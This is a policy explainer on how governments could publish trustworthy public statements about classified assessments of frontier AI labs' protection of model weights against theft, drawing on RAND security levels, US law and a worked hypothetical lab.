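# Turning classified assessments of AI lab security into assurance the public can use

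## What a classified assessment of an AI lab is, and who can make one

Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable AI models. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Governments want to know how hard that copying would be. To find out, officials can read a company's security documents, inspect its data centres, interview its staff, or send a team to attempt a break-in with the company's permission (a red-team exercise). Such an examination, together with its findings, is an assessment. It is classified if officials treat some of the findings as state secrets, in which case only people the government has approved may read all of it.

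Most people with a stake in the answer have no such approval. Customers, investors, allied governments and the general public cannot inspect a lab themselves, and a full account of its weaknesses would help thieves as much as it helped them. A government might instead give them assurance, which is justified confidence that a security claim holds, without revealing the evidence behind it.

### What a thief gets

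RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organisation, studied the theft of model weights by interviewing 32 experts, including six government information-security specialists and eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies. It gives several reasons to worry about the weights in particular. A thief avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Using a stolen model requires computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The thief also escapes the restrictions and monitoring that the developer applies to its customers, and nobody can recall a copy once it has leaked. RAND counted at least one case, arguably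 two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

Weights are also easier to guard than most of what a lab knows. They fill terabytes, so a security team has some chance of noticing a large transfer, and most staff can use a model without ever reading the raw files. An engineer, though, can memorize the architecture and take it with her. In separate work on algorithmic insights, the training techniques that make models cheaper and better, RAND says that a company can put weights on a few secured servers, while insights spread through code, documents and conversation. An assessment of weight security is therefore fairly narrow, since a lab could pass it and still lose years of research because an employee talked.

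Even the narrow question has many parts. RAND listed 38 ways to get at the weights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, wiretaps, tampered hardware and armed break-ins. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Strong defences against one category don't protect against another. If a company with excellent network defences has forgotten a second copy of the weights on a weaker machine, a thief can steal that copy instead.

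### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system could withstand. It first sorted attacking operations into five categories of increasing capacity. Experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible it would be for each category to use each of the 38 attack methods against an average technology company. RAND placed defences against each method at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method, then adjusted each level's list of defences through rounds of consultation.

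| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Examples of what RAND adds at this level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs, internal security reviews |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights only on servers, mandatory outside reviews, rewards for reported bugs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted software interfaces to the weights, an elite outside red team with access to design and code, two independent security layers |
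| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, trial attempts to extract the weights, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation for stored weights, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

RAND's wording gets weaker at higher security levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not be achieved at that time and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

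RAND states that the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that deciding which real systems meet them is difficult and sometimes controversial. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but had more basic disagreements about SL4 and SL5. Some held that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder the strongest states. Two competent teams could therefore inspect the same lab in good faith and disagree about whether it meets SL4. The level also depends on the date, because the feasibility scores reflect attackers' abilities at the time the experts gave the scores.

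A government has something to add at the upper levels. RAND listed a few attack methods because several experts testified that they had been used, although there was no public evidence. Many of the national security experts it interviewed also said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public. A tester who works only from published cases will underestimate such attackers, and the information that could correct this error is mostly classified.

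### How facts about a private company become secret

American officials classify information at three levels, based on how much harm to national security they could reasonably expect from its disclosure. They label it Confidential if they expect damage, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. They often put intelligence that could expose how an agency collects information into a further compartment with its own list of approved readers. This intelligence is called Sensitive Compartmented Information.

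To read classified material, a person needs a clearance, which is the government's decision, after a background investigation, that she can be trusted with material up to a given level. She must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that her duties require that particular information, so a Top Secret clearance does not give access to every Top Secret file. Even a lab's own head of security, if she has no clearance, ordinarily cannot read the classified findings about the systems she runs, and neither can most of the company's directors.

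The classified part of an assessment is usually what the government brings to it or learns during it. A company's own documents do not become classified just because an official has read them. The law limits what officials may classify, and separate rules protect commercial information. For example, an invented developer, Larkmoor, trains frontier models, believes that it meets SL3, and agrees to a joint exercise with a government team. The team reports the following.

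- A foreign intelligence service has been studying the firm that maintains Larkmoor's cooling equipment. Officials know this from intercepted messages.
- The government team got into Larkmoor's office network with a technique that an American agency also uses against targets abroad.
- One research cluster holds a second copy of the weights, behind weaker access controls than the main store.

If officials published what they know about the cooling contractor, the foreign service would learn that someone was reading its messages. Describing the break-in would warn the agency's targets abroad and teach the technique to anyone who read the description. The second copy involves no espionage, and a good private auditor could have found it. But until Larkmoor deletes the copy or protects it properly, publishing the finding would help a thief locate it.

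These reasons for secrecy expire at different times. Larkmoor might fix the stray copy in a week, after which the finding would be mostly embarrassing, but the intercepts could stay sensitive for decades. A fair overall judgment of Larkmoor's security would still have to draw on both, so nobody can produce the public version just by deleting the secret paragraphs.

### Who can make an assessment

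Private auditors can do much of this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for outside audits that cover the whole organisation, including its information security, rather than a single AI system. It proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels to standardise what different audits can and cannot conclude. The first level is a proposed baseline for frontier AI generally, and the second is a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A contract keeps such an audit confidential, and the company needs no security clearance to see its own results. However, auditors normally lack the secret knowledge of attackers described above. An auditor can check Larkmoor against every measure on RAND's SL4 list and still be poorly placed to judge whether those measures would stop a particular intelligence service this year.

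Government agencies have that knowledge, but they have little authority to use it on labs. Three federal documents from the past year are relevant, but none requires an agency to test how well a frontier developer protects its model weights.

The oldest is section 6601 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The text is in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), from AGORA, an archive of AI laws. Congress told the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence and code-making agency, to develop guidance on defending AI technologies against theft by hostile states. The director must identify vulnerabilities, especially those specific to protecting AI from theft or sabotage, and the points in the supply chain or development process where access would help an adversary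 most. He must also set out strategies for detecting attacks and recovering from them. He may work with willing companies. He must publish the guidance, but can do so "at unclassified or classified levels", and he decides which agencies, researchers and firms receive it.

So section 6601 produces advice, not a verdict on any lab, though writing that advice well would presumably require the NSA to learn a lot about how particular labs operate. No guidance under the section had appeared publicly by early December 2026, but a classified version could exist. Meanwhile, in March 2026 the agency issued guidance on the AI supply chain, which the digital-policy project CADE described in *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*, and in October the NSA (2026) joined other agencies in publishing advice on preparing for AI-related incidents.

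A House bill from Representative Darin LaHood in June 2025 comes closer to an assessment. According to the unofficial summary at congress.wiki (2025), it would have the NSA produce an "AI Security Playbook" that identifies weak spots in advanced data centres and among top AI developers, and explains which parts, such as model weights, would do the most harm if stolen. The playbook would still survey the industry's weaknesses rather than grade each company.

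The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, comes closest to authorising an actual test. Section 4(c) gives the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI. The partnerships may include shared threat intelligence, joint AI red-team exercises, help with vetting personnel, joint research, better physical and cyber security for data centres, and the kind of technical support that defence contractors receive.

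Section 4(c) is largely permissive. Companies take part only if they are willing, and the clause lists what partnerships "may" include. Even "AI red-team exercises" is ambiguous, because in the AI industry red-teaming often means trying to make a model misbehave rather than trying to break into a building. The clause's purpose, to secure AI technologies, suggests the break-in meaning but doesn't settle it. Section 4(c) doesn't require results to be reported to anyone, including the public. By early December, two months after the deadline, no news of a partnership under it had emerged, which could mean either that nothing had happened or that the parties were keeping partnerships quiet.

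Two other parts of the memorandum could matter later. In section 3(d), the president called for a classified annex within 90 days, so part of the policy is not public. In section 5(f), he asked for standard methods of testing and verification, including ways to verify "high-security AI systems", at whatever classification level is appropriate. Those methods are for systems that the national security agencies use. But if officials ever applied a secret version of them to a lab, the public might be told that the lab had passed without being able to read either the test or the findings.

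### Model testing is a different thing

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up classified evaluations of AI models rather than of lab security. It is easy to mistake for a programme of lab assessments because it combines frontier models, the NSA and classified evaluation. Section 3(a) directs agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The NSA's director uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The benchmarks measure how good a model is at cyber operations, such as finding and exploiting flaws in other people's software. They do not measure how hard it would be to steal that model. Larkmoor's newest system could score very high while its weights sit on a badly protected server, which would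 be the most worrying combination.

The order mentions protection against insiders and intellectual-property theft in Section 3(b), which sets up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Those safeguards protect the model while the government handles it. Under Section 3(c), none of this may be read as a mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could itself attract attackers.

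Model tests help show how much protection a model's weights need, but they can't show whether that protection is in place. RAND notes that several labs' safety policies already match security requirements to a model's capabilities.

### What the public can see

Even model testing, which used to produce some public reports, now produces fewer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal story that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. An Associated Press article of 8 November, which ABC News (2026) ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, confirms that the centre has stopped publishing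 its research and dates the first questions from Congress to August. By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The same article reports that the centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre had recently begun reporting informally to the White House. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Others think that closeness to the president might bring it prominence and money.

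The halt is not total, since the centre was among the agencies behind October's incident guidance. Resuming the halted reports would not show whether a lab's weights are safe, because those reports dealt with how models perform. The public was never entitled to the earlier publications either. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI first gave the centre's parent agency access to their models made no provision for public transparency about testing.

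Outsiders have also had trouble learning the rules of the new voluntary framework. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September 2026. The Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, according to the news site The Information (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). In August, the NSA's deputy director would not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Outsiders therefore cannot list the labs whose models the government is testing or see the results.

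On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members that receives everyone's reports. Trump called the commitment morally binding, but it creates no legal requirement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized it as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance.

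The audit clause probably does not provide assurance about theft of model weights. According to the text quoted at length in The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor is to judge whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". These are the controls of the first layer, which covers the capabilities and alignment of models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keeping models from hacking into other systems. "Cybersecurity" there refers to a danger that the model might pose to others. A company could choose to have its auditor examine the protection of its weights as well, but the quoted wording does not require it to, and the auditor's reports go to the board.

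As of 5 December 2026, no government is known to have published an assessment of how well a named AI developer protects its weights. But an agency could have put one in a hearing record or procurement file without attracting much notice.

American lawmakers have been more willing to publish on foreign AI companies. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a joint report on the risks of Chinese AI models in the American economy. Its public pages include an annex on the developer Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyberspace force, and a classified annex follows. The report covers the danger to people who use those models, not the theft of weights from American labs, but its format of a public main text with a classified annex would suit a lab assessment too.

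## Deciding what the public statement has to say

Suppose a government has tested the security of Larkmoor, an invented AI developer, and wants to tell the public about the test. Officials should work out what people need to know before they argue about secrecy, because readers will use the statement to make quite different decisions.

- A citizen wants to know whether criminals or a hostile state could get hold of a dangerous model, and whether anyone is making the company fix its weaknesses. A list of technical controls won't help her.
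- A business customer may care mostly about its own data, which could sit on different servers from the weights. It needs to know exactly what the assessors looked at.
- An investor has bet on Larkmoor keeping its models to itself. He needs to know which weaknesses are still open and when the company will close them.
- A legislator deciding whether to regulate needs results that she can compare across companies and over time. She also needs to know if a company refused access.
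- Another government may have its own view of who is likely to attack, so it needs to know which attacker the assessors had in mind and how they tested.

NAAIMES (2026), a network of nine countries and the European Union, has issued shared guidance for outside evaluators of AI. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects such agreed practices to make different evaluators' results easier to compare.

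### What happened at Larkmoor

For the test, Larkmoor claims only that it could withstand a well-resourced criminal group trying to steal its weights. Even a perfect result would not establish SL3, which also covers industrial spies and insiders.

The company and the government team agree on ten objectives that would each be useful to a thief. The team works on them for nearly six weeks in September and October 2026 and achieves four. It gets into the office network, takes over an administrator's account, opens the second copy of the weights on the research cluster, and reaches a data centre's building controls through the cooling contractor's remote maintenance connection. It fails at the other six, which include copying the weights from the main store and entering the data centre in person.

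Larkmoor then makes repairs, and at a retest in November the team cannot repeat the first three attacks. The maintenance connection is still open because Larkmoor cannot replace it without shutting down the cooling. The company promises to replace it by the end of March 2027. The team has found no route from that connection to the weights.

### What belongs in the statement

A reader who can't see the evidence needs ten things.

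| Element | What the statement should tell the reader |
| --- | --- |
| Claim tested | A sentence about the lab that could have turned out false |
| Scope | The sites, systems and copies of the weights that the assessors examined, and what they left out |
| Attacker assumed | The attacker's skill, money and time, and whether an employee helps |
| Methods and access | Whether the assessors broke in, inspected, interviewed or read documents, and what the company refused them |
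| Assessor | Who did the work, who paid, and who could block or edit the statement |
| Date | When the testing took place, and what would make the result out of date |
| Result | What the assessors managed to do, before and after repairs |
| Confidence | How sure the assessors are, and why |
| Unresolved exceptions | How many weaknesses remain, how serious they are, and the deadline for closing them |
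| What is missing | The kinds of material withheld, and whether they affect the conclusion |

The claim is probably the hardest part to get right. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that AI companies don't usually make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She is writing about humans losing control of AI, where the science is young. Theft of weights is easier to define, and companies do make promises about it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found measures to protect weights in 11 of the 12 company policies published by then. But an assessor still has to turn such promises into testable claims.

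Even "withstand" could mean that thieves never get the weights, that the company notices them in time, or that the theft takes impractically long. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), for example, proposes a scheme to lengthen covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. A company using this scheme could honestly claim to withstand some attackers who would eventually succeed if nobody intervened.

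Dates need similar care. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. It recommends that each certification list the conditions it depends on, and that it lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes. For Larkmoor, an obvious condition is that nobody makes another copy of the weights.

Some recent reviews of Anthropic show how to describe access and secrecy briefly, although they concern the behaviour of AI rather than theft. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers both in two short paragraphs at the top. The reviewers say that they worked only from the company's internal report and that their review is fairly lightweight. They also say that Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything, that it redacted nothing,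 and that their conclusions did not change while it reviewed the draft.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) deals with a harder case. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason, which METR published, was that the information could speed up other developers. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Government assessors could publish a similar table, though for classified work even the row headings might need clearance.

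Readers also need reasons to trust the assessor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks for expertise in testing frontier models and for independence, which includes holding no equity in the company. A government team easily meets the equity condition, but it may still have a stake if its own agency uses the company's models or wants the company to keep cooperating.

### Choosing a form

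Short of silence, the least informative option is to announce only that a review took place. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that such a statement could create a false sense of security if people take participation as proof of good practice. They also describe an exit clause under which a developer may block publication of the findings, but the evaluator still discloses the purpose and dates of the work. With such a clause, a bare announcement would be weak evidence of poor results, since a developer with good results would presumably allow their publication.

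A pass-or-fail result is easy to write into a law or a contract, but it fits Larkmoor poorly. Larkmoor failed in October, when the team opened a copy of the weights, and its November result depends on whether the rules tolerate one unresolved weakness. A pass-or-fail result also encourages the company to put its effort into negotiating an easier test.

A graded rating can show partial success, and American inspectors general already give federal agencies maturity ratings for their security programmes. But readers may mistake what the grade measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's policy 90% for sharing evaluation results with relevant parties and 50% for having third parties replicate evaluations. Someone who saw only these numbers could think they graded the company's conduct, when they graded what it wrote in its policy.

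A narrative summary can cover all ten elements, but its writer decides what to include. For example, Charnock and colleagues note that a writer may face pressure to leave out a near miss because it caused no harm, even though it exposed an important weakness. Summaries by different writers are also hard to compare.

A redacted report gives outsiders the most evidence, but it also carries the greatest risk of helping a thief. Readers may still be unable to tell where material was removed. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's earlier Frontier Risk Report left out some supporting context without publicly marking each omission.

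A first statement about weight security would probably work best as a short narrative with a fixed heading for each element. Officials could add a rating once several labs have undergone the same test. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least quarterly, but for assessments of how companies use AI internally. They suggest that embedded assessments of weight security may need a pilot first.

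### Assurance levels

A statement can also describe how thorough the assessment was. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. Unlike RAND's security levels, they rank how much confidence an audit can support. "SL4, audited at AAL-1" would mean that an auditor had spent some weeks checking a claim of protection against very capable attackers and had relied heavily on what the company told them.

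| Level | Typical work | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months on one system, with some non-public information | Most of what the company states | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work on systems and company practices, with internal records and staff interviews | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
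| AAL-3, high | Several years of monitoring, with authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by independent teams, with short-notice inspections and tamper-evident logs | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

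The levels differ most in how well their audits detect deception. Audits at the two lower levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness but are less likely to catch fraud. At AAL-3, an auditor should detect most concealment. AAL-4 is for cases where the company, or a country, might cheat with great skill and resources, and the paper compares audits at this level to verifying an arms treaty.

The cost estimates are very uncertain, as the paper stresses. In January 2026 it described AAL-1 as achievable immediately and projected that AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year. It said AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become possible during 2027 if substantial investment began soon.

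Larkmoor's exercise doesn't fit the scale neatly. It lasted only weeks, as an AAL-1 audit might, but the team gathered direct evidence by breaking in, which is closer to AAL-2. It also used secret knowledge about attackers. The paper explicitly includes national security information only at AAL-4, where it says governments will probably have to take part. Officials would do better to describe the work in words than to assign it an AAL number. The labels can also mislead. "Limited assurance" is the paper's name for a modest amount of checking, but British overseers used the same phrase for an unfavourable conclusion about the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei.

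### What a failed attack proves

Suppose that a team tries 20 times to steal a lab's weights and fails every time. Call the chance that any one attempt succeeds *p*. If *p* stays the same and the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect or predict the others, then the chance of 20 failures is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would still happen 5% of the time:

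(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

So 20 failures out of 20 are compatible with an attack that works about 14% of the time. A thief who made ten independent attempts at those odds would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The team would need 59 straight failures to bring the upper bound down to 5%. Bringing it down to 1% would take 299, and nobody is going to run that many serious break-ins at one company.

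In practice, attempts are seldom independent, because the same few people make them with the same tools and blind spots. This usually weakens the evidence. If the 20 attempts were really four techniques, each tried five times with the same outcome each time, the team has only four independent results, and the upper bound rises to 53%. The defenders may also be on alert after the first attempt, in which case later failures partly reflect vigilance that won't last. And a real thief looks for the easiest way in, and may be willing to wait a year for it, rather than picking an attack at random from the testers' list.

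The testers reached four of ten objectives, but that does not mean thieves have a 40% chance of robbing Larkmoor. People chose those objectives, and some are much harder or more important than others. Each success is firmer evidence, since it proves that a way in existed. The retest proves less, because it shows only that the same team could not repeat three attacks that Larkmoor had specifically prepared for.

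### Two statements about the same result

A company's press office might produce something like this:

> Larkmoor has successfully completed a rigorous classified security assessment with the US government. The assessment found our protections to be broadly consistent with SL3. We have addressed the great majority of findings and remain committed to world-class security.

Most of the statement's sentences are defensible individually, but the statement as a whole is badly misleading. The team did not test SL3, and no test result could clearly contradict "broadly consistent". The statement describes three out of four as "the great majority", and it gives readers no hint that the testers had opened a copy of the weights.

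A better version, from the government agency that ran the test, would be longer and less pleasant for Larkmoor:

> Between 8 September and 16 October 2026, our staff tried to break into Larkmoor with its permission. We tested one claim: that a well-resourced criminal group, without help from an employee, could not steal its model weights. We examined its offices, main data centre and one research cluster, but not its other sites or its cloud suppliers. Larkmoor could correct factual errors in this statement but could not block it. In October the claim was false. We reached four of our ten objectives, and one of them gave us access to a copy of the weights. In a retest that ended on 20 November, three of those four attacks no longer worked. One weakness remains open. We found no route from it to the weights, and Larkmoor has promised to close it by 31 March 2027. We now think that such a group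 would probably fail to steal the weights. We are not certain, because we retested only the attacks that had worked, and other attackers may use other methods. We have withheld technical details and intelligence, which do not change our conclusion about criminal groups. This statement lapses on 31 May 2027, or sooner if Larkmoor moves or copies the weights.

The customer can see that the test did not cover cloud suppliers, and the investor has a date to watch. The phrase about employees is important because criminals do bribe people, and readers should know that the test did not include bribery. A legislator still can't compare Larkmoor with a rival unless the rival is tested against similar objectives.

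The sentence about withheld material is true, but it omits that the open connection belongs to the cooling contractor that a foreign intelligence service has been studying. This makes the remaining weakness more worrying than the public version suggests if the attacker is a state. The agency has stayed within its stated scope, but a hasty reader could still come away too reassured.

### Three tests of trust

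Governments have published conclusions from secret evidence for decades, in fields from telecoms to arms control. A precedent is worth copying only if people had good reason to believe the published conclusions, and three tests help to judge that.

**The assessor has reported unwelcome findings.** An assessor who publishes only good news might be suppressing bad news. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is a modest example of publishing an unwelcome finding. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. One clean report proves little either way, because the lab may have been in good shape, so it is better to look at a series of reports.

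**Outsiders could later check it.** They might use declassified records, a second assessor, or events that confirm or contradict the original conclusion. They can check some narrow questions immediately. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that runs a standard test on an AI model inside a sealed area of a computer chip. The chip signs a record tying the score to that exact model and test, and anyone can verify the signature without seeing the weights. Outsiders still have to trust the chip's maker, and the method covers tests of a model's answers but not physical tests such as a break-in at a company's offices.

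**Decisions changed because of the public statement.** A customer might have cancelled a contract, or a legislature might have amended a law. Repairs are weaker evidence, because private findings can prompt them too. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic fixed one gap in its monitoring of AI agents less than 24 hours after METR identified it, and this didn't require publishing anything. The decisions that count are those of people who had only the public statement to rely on.

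## Agreeing terms of access and secrecy with the company

The agency says in its statement about Larkmoor that the company could correct factual errors but could not block publication. That is true only if Larkmoor agreed to it before the test. Officials can test a lab only if it agrees, so the company can attach conditions. After a bad result, the company has a strong reason to hold the agency to any secrecy it promised. Before the test nobody knows the result, and a company that expects to do well may accept publication.

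Federal law adds restrictions. Some take effect when the company hands over a document and depend on how the company labels it. If the agency accepts Larkmoor's network diagrams under the wrong law, it may be unable to publish a conclusion that draws on them.

### The 2015 information-sharing act

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 so that companies could tell the government and each other about attacks without fear of lawsuits. It covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". The definition of an indicator in the U.S. Code (2017) includes a security vulnerability, even without evidence of an attack, so a memo from Larkmoor about the poorly guarded second copy of its weights would probably count.

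Once a company shares an indicator under the Act, agencies must withhold it from the public "without discretion", in the words of the U.S. Code. They may use it only for listed purposes, such as cybersecurity or prosecuting espionage. They may not use it to regulate the company's lawful activities, although it can inform general rules on cybersecurity. The company keeps its trade-secret protection.

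The U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* section does not change whistleblower protections or the government's classification rules, and a company may still lawfully disclose its own records. But the ban on release by agencies has no stated exception for company consent. Officials who plan to publish a fact should therefore obtain it without relying on the company to share it. For example, a weakness that the government team discovers by breaking in is arguably not something Larkmoor shared.

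The Act may lapse this month. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and on 12 November Congress extended it to 30 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A spending law of 3 February then renewed it until the end of September and covered the earlier gap retroactively (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). The latest stopgap runs out on 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). In early November, the House's version of the annual defence bill contained a ten-year extension, but the Senate's did not (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long extension to include limits on government pressure over online speech.

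If the Act lapsed, it would still protect what Larkmoor shared in October, because its protections continue for information the government obtained before the expiry date. But Larkmoor has until March 2027 to replace the cooling contractor's connection, and the Act might not cover its reports on that work.

### Protected critical infrastructure information

A 2002 law protects information about weaknesses in critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would do the country serious harm. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs the programme that provides this protection. According to CISA's *PCII Program Frequently Asked Questions*, the protected material includes vulnerability assessments, security testing and risk audits. The 2002 law therefore suits an assessment of Larkmoor better than the 2015 Act does, if a frontier lab counts as critical infrastructure,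 which is debatable. The company must volunteer the information, ask for protection in writing and certify that the material is not customarily public. The programme's office then decides whether it qualifies.

Under the U.S. Code (2024), the protection covers even the company's identity. Without the company's written consent, nobody may use the information directly in a civil lawsuit, and officials may not disclose it for purposes outside the programme. An official who knowingly leaks it faces up to a year in prison and loses her job. The law makes exceptions for criminal investigations, Congress and the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. Officials may also use facts they obtained independently.

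The main danger for a public statement is that the whole report may end up marked as protected if one paragraph of the assessment relies on Larkmoor's submission. CISA requires officials to put a cover sheet and markings on any product they create from protected material. The marking stays until the programme's manager decides that the information no longer qualifies or Larkmoor asks for its removal. But the 2002 law, unlike the 2015 Act, expressly allows disclosure with the company's written consent, which Larkmoor can give in advance.

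### Freedom-of-information requests

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, such as the intercepted messages about Larkmoor's cooling contractor. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute makes secret, including material protected by the 2002 and 2015 laws and companies' filings in foreign-investment reviews. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else, and would probably protect most of what Larkmoor hands over.

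The leading case on Exemption 4 is *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in food stamps every year. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 retailers but withheld their sales figures. Lower courts ordered it to release the figures because it had not shown that disclosure would cause the shops "substantial competitive harm". The Supreme Court reversed them, and Gorsuch (2019) wrote for the majority that Congress had never put that test in the law. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

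So nobody needs to prove that Larkmoor would lose customers if the information were published. A 2016 amendment to FOIA still requires an agency to reasonably foresee some harm from release before withholding information, but judges disagree about how much this requirement adds when the information is commercial.

The court did not decide whether the government's assurance is essential. Several courts have since held that it is not, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* page. But the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* says that information loses its confidential character on submission if the agency told the company in advance that it would publish it. A judge who thinks assurances are irrelevant might not accept this, so an agency would be wise to get the company's express consent as well.

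Consent can also be withdrawn. The Department of Justice's guide to Exemption 4 describes a case about the blueprints of an antique aircraft. An appeals court said that documents stop being secret once their owner lets the government release them. But it upheld secrecy because the permission had later been withdrawn and the man requesting the blueprints had not challenged the withdrawal. Larkmoor's consent should therefore be irrevocable.

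Even the list of companies that took part may be withheld. The same guide cites a 2015 ruling that protected the names of companies in a government security pilot because disclosure could affect them commercially. But a 2023 appeals ruling held that commercial consequences alone do not make information commercial. The refusal to release documents about the model-testing framework suggests that an outsider cannot rely on either ruling to find out which labs the government has tested.

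### The Trade Secrets Act and private promises

FOIA's exemptions let an agency withhold a record but do not forbid it to publish one. The Trade Secrets Act, however, makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose, without legal authority, a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or "style of work", among other things. The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison, and dismissal. The federal appeals court in Washington held in 1987 that the Act covers at least as much as Exemption 4, so an official who publishes Larkmoor's confidential information may be committing a crime even if she means to serve the public. She could be less cautious if Larkmoor had agreed to the publication in writing.

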